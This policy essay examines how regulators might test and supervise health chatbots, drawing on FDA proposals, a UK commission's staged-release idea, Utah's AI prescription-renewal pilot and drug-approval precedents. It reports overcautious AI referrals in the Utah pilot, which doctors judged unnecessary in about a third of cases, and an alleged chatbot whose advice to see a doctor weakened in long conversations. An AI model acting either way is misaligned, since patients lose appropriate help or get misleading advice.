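A chatbot that calls an attack mild isn't telling the user what to do, but many people would take it as permission to stay at home. The chatbot's maker can't know in advance which users will describe a dangerous attack, so it would make sense to rate the whole triage function as directing action with severe consequences. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA contrasts telling a patient to seek emergency care with merely giving a risk score for a future heart problem.

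Lenz compares the axes to an international standard that rates risk by the probability and severity of harm. On that reading, more independent software is riskier because fewer people check its work. This reading can understate the risk of patient-facing software. Suppose two systems each make a dangerous error in 5% of cases. One prepares prescriptions for a doctor, who catches 80% of the errors, so 1% of patients remain at risk. The other only advises patients, who catch 10%, so 4.5% remain at risk. The prescribing system is further along the FDA's first axis, even though the advice leaves more patients at risk.

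The FDA is considering whether software for patients carries more risk because patients are less able to judge its answers. It also asks about conversations that become more directive as they continue, and about the harm from both under-triage and over-triage.

### Testing competence

The FDA is considering an assessment modelled on medical training to decide whether a device is good enough to release. Just as doctors pass exams and then treat patients under supervision, a device would go through benchmarking and then what the agency calls clinical confirmation.

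Benchmarking means running the device through a fixed set of tests, which could cover medical knowledge, reasoning, safety, communication, and whether the device performs as well in new situations. The company would set the scoring rules and pass mark beforehand. The FDA also asks whether independent organisations could run some of the tests or maintain the test cases. Independent control of the cases would help keep them secret, so that a company could not train its model on them.

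Clinical confirmation would check the device under realistic conditions. According to Hall Render, the options include:

- running it on information from past patients
- "shadow deployment", in which it works alongside normal care but nobody acts on its output
- having people play patients in standardised cases
- asking clinicians to judge its answers in real cases
- a prospective study, which follows patients as they use it.

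The FDA does not expect every device to need a prospective study. The choice of test method could decide whether a chatbot passes. In the Oxford study, the models did far better alone than when people used them. Tests on past records or in shadow deployment would miss a gap like this, because no patient reads the chatbot's replies in those tests.

The company would have to test the finished product, not just the general-purpose model underneath it. A start-up that built a symptom app on another company's model, for example, would have to show that its own app was safe. To help, the FDA suggests that model developers could voluntarily give the agency confidential information about their models, which app makers could then cite in their applications. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) gives model cards, which summarize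 how a model works and performs, as one form this information could take.

Filing this information would not authorise the model for any medical use. An app could go through the whole assessment, while a general-purpose chatbot running on the same model could answer the same questions without being assessed if it was not legally a medical device.

### Less certainty before release

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release if the company monitored the device closely afterwards. The company might repeat the benchmarks, have independent clinicians review samples of the device's output, and watch for signs of declining performance. The agency raises the possibility of using other AI systems as monitors, though those would need testing too.

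Regulators learn little from a pre-release test of a chatbot if its maker replaces the model a few months later. Under an existing procedure, a company can describe changes in advance and then make them without applying again, but Hall Render points out that changes to generative AI are hard to specify that far ahead.

However, early users would bear more of the risk. They would be even worse off if the FDA accepted weaker evidence for premarket approval, because that approval can prevent injured patients from suing.

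Lenz, who advises companies on device regulation, thinks the proposed testing before release fits the FDA's existing procedures but that the monitoring may require new legal authority. The FDA has offered a similar trade in earlier guidance, but Lenz says it has been reluctant to make it in practice. Lenz also faults the paper for not explaining how a company should define what a generative AI device is supposed to do. Without that definition, a meaningful pass mark would be hard to set.

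According to Covington, the FDA did not explain which generative AI products count as devices, a more basic gap for chatbots. The agency also did not specify how much evidence each level of risk would require, or how the two axes relate to its three existing device classes. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants the FDA to keep to the statutory definition of a device. If that definition excludes ChatGPT, none of the proposed tests would apply to it.

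Formal rules may be years away. Covington notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on an earlier generation of medical AI in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that key guidance followed years later. Until then, the agency may set policy through its decisions on individual products, as it did in 2020, when it first accepted plans for future software changes.

### Britain's learner plates

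The UK's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which the MHRA set up in 2025, published its recommendations on September 10. According to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), the commission wants the regulator to authorise new AI models in stages. It compares this to the L-plates that learner drivers display in Britain. A new model would start under close supervision and tight restrictions, and get fuller authorisation once it had proved safe in real use.

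Monitoring would continue for as long as the product was in use. The public could look up a device's safety information, including reports of adverse incidents. Such a record would have been useful to Theranos's customers, who had no easy way to find out that others had received wrong results.

HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the commission proposed fines for manufacturers that break the rules and a clearer definition of when software is a medical device. The commission also found that many manufacturers place their own AI products in the lowest-risk class, so regulators have a limited understanding of the risks. Some of these products may need outside scrutiny before release. The commission also recommended that health departments work together to ensure patients can get redress for substandard care involving AI.

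The learner-plate idea suits hospitals better than homes, because someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain at home has no supervisor. The commission suggests that health-care providers could supervise new models by trying them out with extra controls, much as an instructor supervises a learner driver.

The MHRA's announcement concerns AI-enabled medical devices and does not mention general-purpose chatbots. Whether the recommendations would cover them depends largely on the new definition. If that definition were still based on the developer's claims, as the MHRA's 2023 position was, a general-purpose chatbot offered without medical claims could remain outside the regulatory system.

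The recommendations are not yet policy. The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) promises a separate cross-government response, which does not appear to have been published by early December.

### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and allowed it to waive state rules temporarily so that companies could test AI under supervision. On January 6, 2026, the state announced an agreement with Doctronic, which runs a free health chatbot and sells video appointments with doctors for $39. Doctronic's AI would renew prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression.

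Doctronic argues in its proposal, attached to Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), that prescription renewals are a sensible place to start. All but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas. Clinicians often renew a prescription without contact with the patient, or after asking a standard set of questions. A patient who can't get a renewal may stop taking the drug.

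The pilot has three phases:

| Phase | What a doctor does |
|---|---|
| One | Approves each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Reviews each renewal soon after the AI issues it |
| Three | Reviews a random sample |

Healthesystems reports that Phase One was to cover the first 250 patients. Doctronic must show consistent safety before moving to the next phase.

The AI in Utah's pilot can renew 192 drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time, according to Mello (2026), in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*. It cannot start a new drug, change a patient's treatment or handle controlled substances. Medical Economics (2026) adds that the pilot excludes higher-risk medicines and those that need regular laboratory tests. The AI must refer a patient to a doctor if it detects a worrying symptom or a possible drug interaction, and patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor's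 review.

### Responsibility for mistakes in Utah

The state's licensing division agreed not to take action against Doctronic for letting its AI authorise prescription renewals. It also agreed not to discipline a Doctronic clinician whose only role is to be the named prescriber, with no direct patient contact. In the later phases, a renewal could therefore carry the name of a clinician whom the division would not hold responsible for it.

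Patients keep their right to sue, and Doctronic has malpractice insurance for the AI. But Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports Michelle Mello's concern that the company's terms of service disclaim liability for harm caused by its products. An injured patient might have to persuade a court to disregard those terms before the insurance would help.

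Utah could waive only its own rules, and the agreement leaves federal law in force. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene.

The agreement does not cover Doctronic's free chatbot, which gives people information about medical problems they describe. According to the company's proposal, it serves tens of thousands of people a day. A wrong answer about chest pain could do more harm than a mistaken renewal of a blood pressure drug, yet the state's phased review covers only renewals.

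### The first five months

Doctronic supported its application with a study of 500 online urgent-care appointments, which its chief executive co-wrote. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. The study measured agreement with clinicians, which had proved a weak guide to the quality of Watson's advice, and it tested the AI on new complaints instead of prescription renewals.

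The pilot has produced more relevant evidence. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the state's figures for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It passed the other 28% to a doctor, who thought this was appropriate 69% of the time. For every 1,000 requests, that works out as follows:

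| AI's decision | Doctor's opinion | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Wanted more information | 65 |
| Pass to a doctor | Agreed | 193 |
| Pass to a doctor | Thought it overcautious | 87 |

Across both kinds of decision, doctors agreed with the AI about 85% of the time. The 65 renewals that doctors questioned matter most for safety, because in Phase Three the AI would issue most such renewals without a doctor seeing them. Doctors often wanted to see laboratory results, even though the pilot was meant to exclude drugs that need regular testing.

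Wanting more information does not mean a renewal would have been harmful, and Doctronic had rated the risk in cases of disagreement as minor to moderate at most. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

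The 91% could also be too favourable, because doctors based their decisions on the information the AI had gathered and might not have noticed a problem it never asked about. The patient's medical records could reveal some of these problems. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the state should make access to those records a condition of the pilot.

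The state did not yet have good evidence that patients benefited. It had planned to measure most benefits in later phases, after establishing that the system was safe. Mello notes that there were no plans for an independent evaluation.

Random checks in Phase Three could easily miss a rare but serious error. Suppose the AI makes one such error in every 1,000 renewals and doctors review a random 5% of them. Over 10,000 renewals, the AI would make about ten serious errors, but there would be a 61% chance that none was among the 500 renewals the doctors checked.

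### The licensing board's objection

Utah's Medical Licensing Board, which regulates the state's doctors, learned of the pilot only after it had started. Eleven of its 14 members signed a letter on April 20 calling on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, because a doctor has to check for side effects and new drug interactions and make sure the drug is still working (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Without that check, a patient could stay on the wrong treatment for years.

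The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that doctors were still approving every renewal and that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. The state offered to share data with the board and consult it on future pilots, but noted that the board's role was advisory.

The state's answer was reasonable for Phase One, when the pilot was close to ordinary practice, but it left open whether the AI should eventually work without a doctor approving each renewal. The American College of Physicians (ACP) urged the board to oppose that step unless independent evidence showed it was safe and effective.

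Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, reported on October 9 that the programme had grown to include pilots with three other companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and that two of the state's large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on. Doctronic's agreement, signed in October 2025, was for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to a year. The original term would therefore have ended in October 2026 unless the state had extended it or agreed a later starting date.

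### Approval, licensing or staged release

The proposals draw on three ways of controlling medical AI:

| | Approval as a device | A licence like a doctor's | Supervised release in stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A device regulator, such as the FDA | A licensing board | A regulator or, in Utah, a state policy office |
| Main evidence | Tests for a stated medical use | Exams, supervised practice and regular reassessment | Results from real patients at each stage |
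| Who can stop the product | The regulator | The board, by suspending the licence | The supervising body, which in Utah can end the agreement at any time |

Device approval suits a product with a clear purpose, such as detecting strokes on brain scans, but is harder to apply to a chatbot that might answer questions about a rash, a blood test and a child's fever within an hour. A licence could cover this wider range, just as a family doctor's licence covers many diseases. TechTarget describes an article in which Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, argues for licensing because AI tools increasingly work like clinicians and need common standards of readiness.

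The comparison with doctors has limits. A doctor who has passed an exam usually still knows the same medicine a month later, but a company can replace its chatbot's model overnight. A licensing board might also hesitate to suspend a popular chatbot, because that would affect millions of people, including many whom the chatbot was helping, whereas suspending a dangerous doctor affects the patients of one practice. US states license doctors separately, so a chatbot licensed the same way could be legal in Utah and banned in Nevada unless the states agreed on a common standard.

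Staged release provides evidence from real patients while limiting how many could be hurt. It is too late to do this for chatbots that are already public, but a regulator could require it for new models. The early groups would have to be small, because releasing a new model to 1% of the people who ask ChatGPT about health each week would expose about 3 million people. Mello also warns of "scope creep", in which a company changes an accepted product without the scrutiny it first received.

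In Utah, the AI policy office could cancel the pilot but was not a medical body, and the doctors sat on a board that could only advise. A national system for chatbots would work better if the body that judged their medical safety could also order a company to withdraw a model.

These approaches can be combined. The FDA's competency assessment already borrows from medical licensing, and its proposed monitoring resembles the later stages of a supervised release. Staged release is probably the best fit for chatbots because their makers change them often. It would still need a legal basis, which in the United States means either treating the chatbot's medical functions as a device or passing a new law.

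### Whether a clinician should always review the advice

Some critics would not let AI make these decisions alone at any stage. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objected to pilots in which doctors review only the first group of cases and human oversight then becomes occasional. A doctor who reviews each case can catch an error before it reaches the patient, and could lose their licence over a mistake. Mello adds that doctors can use prescription-renewal visits to offer preventive care, such as a cancer screening.

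Utah's figures partly support this view. Doctors wanted more information before approving 9% of the renewals the AI recommended, so they were evidently not approving everything automatically. That might change if the AI became more accurate and the work more monotonous. Cancer doctors who used Watson outside their own specialty changed many of their decisions after seeing its advice, so a human reviewer is not always an independent check.

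About 40 million people ask ChatGPT health questions each day. If doctors spent two minutes per person reviewing its answers, the work would take about 167,000 doctors, each working eight hours a day. Reviewing only the answers to personal questions would still take about 32,000 doctors, if 19% of the questions were personal, as in Microsoft's data.

Delay could also be dangerous. When a user's symptoms suggest a heart attack, the chatbot should tell them to call an ambulance without waiting for a doctor to approve the answer. The case for human review is much stronger when the chatbot is about to tell someone with possibly serious symptoms to stay at home. Limiting review to those answers would require fewer doctors, but it would depend on the chatbot detecting that the symptoms might be serious, which ChatGPT Health often failed to do with asthma.

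## What evidence should be required before and after release

Doctors cannot review millions of chatbot answers a day, so users' safety depends largely on testing before release and monitoring afterwards. The FDA has dealt with a similar problem in some drugs and genetic tests that Americans buy without seeing a clinician, and it has made companies show that ordinary people can understand and use these products.

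### Nonprescription drugs

A company that wants to sell a drug without a prescription may need three kinds of consumer study. A label-comprehension study asks people to read the label and answer questions about invented situations, such as whether a pregnant woman can take the drug. The FDA's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) recommends including people who read poorly and setting a target in advance for each of the most important messages. The company meets a target only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is above it. With 300 participants and a target of 90%, about 94% would have to answer correctly.

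In a self-selection study, people decide whether a nonprescription drug is right for them, given their own health. If people with diabetes should not take the drug, a participant with diabetes chooses correctly by turning it down. The FDA's *Self-Selection Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2013) warns that someone who chooses correctly may still use the drug incorrectly. Companies can check for this with an actual-use study, which follows people as they use the drug.

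In 2007 Merck asked FDA advisers for the third time to support selling its cholesterol drug lovastatin without a prescription. The advisers generally agreed that the drug was safe and effective, but voted 10 to 2 against the request, according to MDedge's *FDA Panel Rejects OTC Switch for Lovastatin*. The request failed because of problems with self-selection, which is consumers' ability to judge whether a drug is appropriate for them. In Merck's study, about 72% of participants judged this correctly.

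Even that figure overstated how well the label worked. Of the 662 people who saw one version of the label, 439 correctly turned the drug down and only 34 correctly chose it. KFF Health News' *FDA Panel Rejects Merck Statin Mevacor for OTC Status* reports that about a quarter of all participants would have taken the drug even though their risk was too low. If the same was true of this group, only about one in six of those who chose the drug were right to do so. A chatbot's overall triage accuracy can mislead in the same way if most of the test cases are easy.

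### An app as a condition of sale

Since May 2025, the FDA's *Nonprescription Drug Product With an Additional Condition for Nonprescription Use* (2024) has let companies sell a drug without a prescription when a label is not enough, if customers first complete an extra step, such as a questionnaire in an app. Hayes (2025), in *Convergence*, reports that the FDA wants companies to write and test a complete label before proposing an extra step. Theresa Michele, who directs the agency's nonprescription drug office, complained that companies often pick only the warnings they like.

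AstraZeneca was expected to apply first, with the statin rosuvastatin. In a trial, 1,196 people entered their cholesterol, blood pressure and other medicines into a web app, which told them to use the drug, not use it, or ask a doctor. The app's answer matched a clinician's assessment for 90.7% of them, according to the American College of Cardiology's *TACTiC* (2024). LDL cholesterol fell by an average of 35.5% over six months of treatment.

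This suggests that software can help people make a choice that many got wrong with a label alone, although the lovastatin study used a different drug and a different measure. Participants also met a clinician online before starting treatment, so the trial did not show what would happen without one. The app's task was much simpler than a chatbot's, because it asked fixed questions about one drug.

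### 23andMe

The genetic testing company 23andMe had been selling its service for more than five years when the FDA told it to stop in November 2013. It advertised reports on 254 diseases and conditions from a saliva sample. The FDA's *Warning Letter* (2013) stated that after more than 14 meetings and teleconferences, the FDA still had no assurance that the tests were valid. The agency feared that a false positive for a BRCA mutation could lead a woman to have unnecessary surgery, or that someone might change their warfarin dose because of a wrong result.

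The company's health reports came back a few at a time. In February 2015 the FDA authorised a test for carriers of Bloom syndrome, a rare inherited disorder, according to ESMO's *FDA Permits Marketing of First Direct to Consumer Genetic Carrier Test* (2015). Reports on the risk of ten conditions followed in April 2017. Brennan (2017) writes in *FDA Approves First DTC Tests Evaluating Genetic Risk Information* that the company had shown that its tests detected the right variants and that users understood more than 90% of the information in the reports.

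The FDA authorised a BRCA report in March 2018, with conditions it later set out in its *Classification of the Cancer Predisposition Risk Assessment System* (2025). The test must be more than 99% accurate for every variant it reports. In a study of untrained people working under a time limit, at least 90% of answers must generally be correct on each important concept, including what to do about the result. The company must publish its data, and any change that could significantly affect safety requires new data.

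A test can meet these standards and still miss most of the people at risk. 23andMe's BRCA report originally covered three variants found mainly in people with Ashkenazi Jewish ancestry, although thousands of other BRCA variants can cause disease. *Direct-to-consumer genetic testing* estimates that checking only those three would miss about 80% of carriers in the general population. The FDA therefore requires a warning that a negative result does not rule out other variants. Similarly, a chatbot could do very well on the emergencies it was tested on and badly on others.

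### Five stages of testing

These precedents suggest a sequence of studies for chatbots, starting with the fastest. The FDA's proposed competency assessment and Britain's proposal to authorise new models in stages could both use this sequence.

| Stage | What it can detect | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Written cases | Missed emergencies and unnecessary alarms when the facts are supplied | Whether users would supply those facts |
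| Simulated patients | Failure to ask questions, and advice that weakens during a conversation | How real people word things and react |
| Members of the public acting out scenarios | Whether people understand the advice and choose the right care | What they would do when ill |
| Supervised use by real patients | Errors with real symptoms and incomplete histories | Rare errors, and behaviour when nobody is watching |
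| Monitoring after release | Rare errors, and whether people follow the advice | Harm that nobody connects with the chatbot |

Scenario tests with members of the public are the closest equivalent of a label-comprehension study. In the Oxford study, people using chatbots chose the right level of care at most 44.2% of the time, far below the 90% comprehension standard for 23andMe's reports. Choosing care is harder than understanding a printed report, so 90% may be too high a target. But a company should have to set a target beforehand and meet it among people who read poorly as well as among everyone else.

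Testers should also run each written case several times, because a chatbot can give different answers to the same message. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that, for requests a model should refuse, one run of a small open model matched its usual response 92.5% of the time. Three runs raised agreement to 95%.

Supervised testing is the most expensive stage. In the AMIE study by Brodeur and colleagues, a doctor had to watch every conversation. If 1% of patients in such a study had an emergency, a team would need 30,000 conversations to observe 300 emergencies. At 15 minutes each, watching them would take one doctor about four years of full-time work. Researchers could find emergencies faster in a hospital waiting room, but those patients have already decided to seek care.

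### How many emergencies a test needs

Suppose a chatbot misses a share *p* of emergencies. The chance that it misses none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a given miss rate with 95% confidence, a tester needs enough cases that a chatbot with that rate would have no more than a 5% chance of a perfect score:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *p*

If a chatbot misses none of 300 emergencies, its true miss rate is probably below 3 ÷ 300, or 1%. This estimate is known as the rule of three. Drug regulators use it when a feared side effect does not appear in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

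| Miss rate to rule out | Emergencies needed, with none missed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 30 |
| 1% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 |

If the chatbot misses one emergency, the tester needs about 475 cases to rule out a miss rate of 1%, and if it misses two, about 630. A good chatbot can also fail the test by chance. One that truly misses 0.5% of emergencies has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 without a miss, so a company would be wise to plan a larger test.

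Small tests are especially likely to miss rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that if a model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts, a test with 313 prompts has a 73% chance of finding no harmful answers. Even a perfect score on the 28 emergencies in the psychiatric study described earlier would have ruled out only miss rates above about 10%.

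The 300 cases have to differ from one another. Mount Sinai's 64 emergency responses came from four vignettes, and collecting 236 more responses to those four would have revealed little about strokes. The cases should also resemble the emergencies users bring, in roughly the same proportions. A separate 1% limit for children would require 300 children's emergencies.

### What a small error rate means at scale

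Each day, 40 million people ask ChatGPT health questions. If 19% of them have a real problem, as in Microsoft's data, and 1% of those problems are emergencies, people would bring 76,000 emergencies to ChatGPT each day. The 1% is an assumption, and the true share could be much lower or higher.

| Miss rate | Missed per day | Missed per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7,600 | 2.8 million |
| 1% | 760 | 277,000 |
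| 0.1% | 76 | 28,000 |

A chatbot could therefore pass a test of 300 emergencies without error and still miss hundreds every day. Many of these users would come to no harm, because they would call an ambulance when they got worse or a relative would insist on it. At a 1% miss rate, the chatbot would also give the right advice in more than 75,000 emergencies a day. Whether that makes it a good product depends on what those people would have done without it.

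### What to compare a chatbot with

The FDA's discussion paper suggests comparing a device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician, according to Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026). A panel is usually the harder standard, because its members can correct one another's mistakes. The best argument for comparing chatbots with doctors is that a chatbot can replace a doctor's visit. In the Gallup survey, 14% of recent users had skipped a provider because of what AI told them. These people are worse off if the chatbot is not as good as the provider, even if it is better than a search engine.

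A telephone triage line is a fairer comparison for a chatbot, since the nurse can't examine the caller either. A government could also provide a triage line instead, so if the chatbot is more dangerous, public money might be better spent on hiring nurses.

Comparing chatbots with web search has the advantage that most adults use web search, and few would call a nurse instead if chatbots disappeared. But AI-written search summaries now make this comparison harder.

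Without a chatbot, someone who has no doctor, no advice line and little skill at searching has to decide alone. Requiring the chatbot to equal a doctor protects this person from advice that is worse than a doctor's, even though they would not have seen a doctor anyway.

The same data can lead to opposite conclusions about a chatbot, depending on what it is compared with. Suppose a chatbot recognises 85% of emergencies. The figures below for web search and for people deciding alone come from the symptom checker studies, which used different cases. The figures for doctors and telephone lines are assumptions.

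| Compared with | Emergencies recognised | Chatbot's result per 1,000 emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor | 95% | 100 more missed |
| A telephone line | 85% | No difference |
| A web search | 64% | 210 fewer missed |
| Deciding alone | 73% | 120 fewer missed |

Finding out what users would do without this chatbot could settle much of the dispute. If their only alternatives were seeing a doctor and deciding alone, the chatbot would reduce total missed emergencies as long as fewer than about 55% of them would have seen a doctor. If 140 out of 1,000 people (14%) would have seen one, there would be 14 more missed emergencies among those 140 and 103 fewer among the other 860. A randomised trial that left one group to its usual sources of advice would measure the overall effect directly.

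The average effect of actual use is the right test of whether a chatbot should be available at all. But a good average is a poor reason to accept the 14 extra misses, which affect people who had a safer option. A company could reduce them by having the chatbot ask whether the user can see a doctor soon, and by holding it to a doctor's standard before it tells someone with worrying symptoms that they don't need to see one.

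These comparisons also leave out false alarms, so any standard needs a limit on over-triage as well.

### Updates, long conversations and scope

Chatbot makers often replace their models, so a sensible rule would resemble the one for 23andMe, which requires new data for changes that could significantly affect safety. Tests with written cases and simulated patients are largely automatic, so a company could repeat them after every update. It could repeat the studies with people when it introduces a new model or changes how the chatbot asks questions.

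The psychiatric study found that newer models are not always better at triage, so re-testing is worthwhile, but small declines are hard to detect. If each version were tested on different cases, a tester would need about 2,300 emergencies per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 1% to 2%. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) recommends calculating the sample size beforehand from the smallest difference that matters to patients, but notes that the need for human reviewers can limit the number of cases.

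Someone other than the company should keep the test cases secret and replace them regularly, so that the company can't train its next model on them, deliberately or not.

Long conversations need a separate test. Scott Winters alleges that as his conversations with ChatGPT grew longer, it recommended less often that he see a provider. A tester could check this by introducing the same emergency at the first, fiftieth and five hundredth message of simulated conversations. If the chatbot recognised the emergency less often in the longer conversations, the company could make it start a fresh assessment whenever a user mentions a new symptom.

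Deciding what to test is the hardest problem, because nobody can test every question a user might ask. The FDA handled 23andMe's long list of conditions by authorising a few at a time. A regulator could similarly require evidence for the kinds of question where wrong answers are most dangerous, such as those about chest pain, pregnancy, sick children and medicine doses. For subjects without such evidence, the chatbot could still explain a condition but would send people with symptoms to a clinician sooner. Users would get less help with uncommon complaints, and the company would have a reason to test more of them.

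### Monitoring after release

The usual way to find harm after release is to collect reports of incidents. A chatbot company could add a button for reporting bad advice, and hospitals could ask patients who sought care late whether they had consulted a chatbot. Such reports can quickly reveal a new kind of failure but not how common it is, since most people will never connect a bad outcome with the advice. For similar reasons, drug regulators advise against using voluntary reports to estimate how often a side effect occurs.

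Many respondents to the British commission's call for evidence wanted more than this. The MHRA (2026) summarises 761 responses. In one, an industry organisation called for moving from "reactive incident reporting" to continuous monitoring. In another, a public body wanted companies to investigate the causes of missed diagnoses and near-misses as well as injuries.

Clinicians could review a random sample of conversations. If 1% of personal health conversations involve an emergency and the chatbot misses 1% of those, reviewers would have to read about 10,000 conversations to find one miss. Software could flag the conversations most likely to involve an emergency, but reviewers would still need to sample the rest, because the software might miss the same signs as the chatbot.

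Companies could also ask users what happened to them, as Google did two weeks after people used *SymptomAI*, but the most badly harmed users would be among the least likely to reply. A more reliable study would follow a defined group of users and compare them with similar people who did not use the chatbot. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* did this for a painkiller already on the market. Its planned sample of 1,250 patients was large enough to rule out a rate of liver problems above 2.4 per 1,000 if no cases occurred. It included comparison groups because some patients would develop liver problems anyway. Some chatbot users would likewise become seriously ill whatever the advice.

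Outside researchers can do little of this without the companies' data. Goodman and Morgan (2026) point out in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research* that access will depend on what companies share voluntarily, and that without independent research, careful review may come only after patients are hurt. Companies have a legitimate reason to be cautious, because people tell chatbots things they would not want a stranger to read. Researchers could run their analyses on the company's computers, take away only totals, and get users' consent before linking conversations to medical records. A legal duty to provide this access would be better than relying on goodwill, because companies with worse results have less reason to share their data.

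### Who should pay

Makers should pay for most of the testing, because they profit from the product and can spread the cost over many users. But they should not also choose the cases and grade the answers, as Babylon's employees helped to do. A levy on companies could fund an independent body to do both. A programme costing $30 million a year would cost 10 cents a year for each of the 300 million people who ask ChatGPT about health in a week.

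The levy should depend on the number of users, so that a small company with a good product isn't priced out. Public money should also pay for some of the work. A bank of secret test cases would serve every company and regulator, and studies of what people do without a chatbot would help in evaluating any product.

### The cost of delay

The strongest objection to these requirements is that people without care would have to wait for help. Lovastatin's supporters made the same argument. Alastair Wood, who chaired an earlier meeting of FDA advisers, called the worry that people would wrongly choose the drug "paternalistic", according to Healio (2005). In 2007 another adviser, Thomas Pickering, said there was "a huge, unmet need" for statins. Fewer than half of eligible Americans take a statin, and some who went without lovastatin after the advisers' votes presumably had heart attacks it would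 have prevented.

However, the advisers had good evidence that people chose badly, and the rosuvastatin app shows that a company can help them choose better. The lesson for chatbots is to ask for evidence that makers can gather quickly and to let them fix the problems they find.

Delay can also cause harm when a new model is better than the old one. If an update would halve the miss rate from 2% to 1%, each day of waiting would mean 760 more missed emergencies at the scale assumed above, or about 46,000 over a 60-day study. If the update doubled the rate instead, releasing it untested would also add missed emergencies. Nobody knows before testing whether an update is better or worse, so the fast tests should come first. Tests with written cases and simulated patients take days, and the Oxford team collected its data from the public in under three months.

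A company could then release the update to a small share of users while the slower studies continued, and keep the old model for everyone else. Products already in use could stay available during testing unless they showed a serious fault. That way, people without a doctor would keep the chatbot they have and wait days or weeks for a better one.
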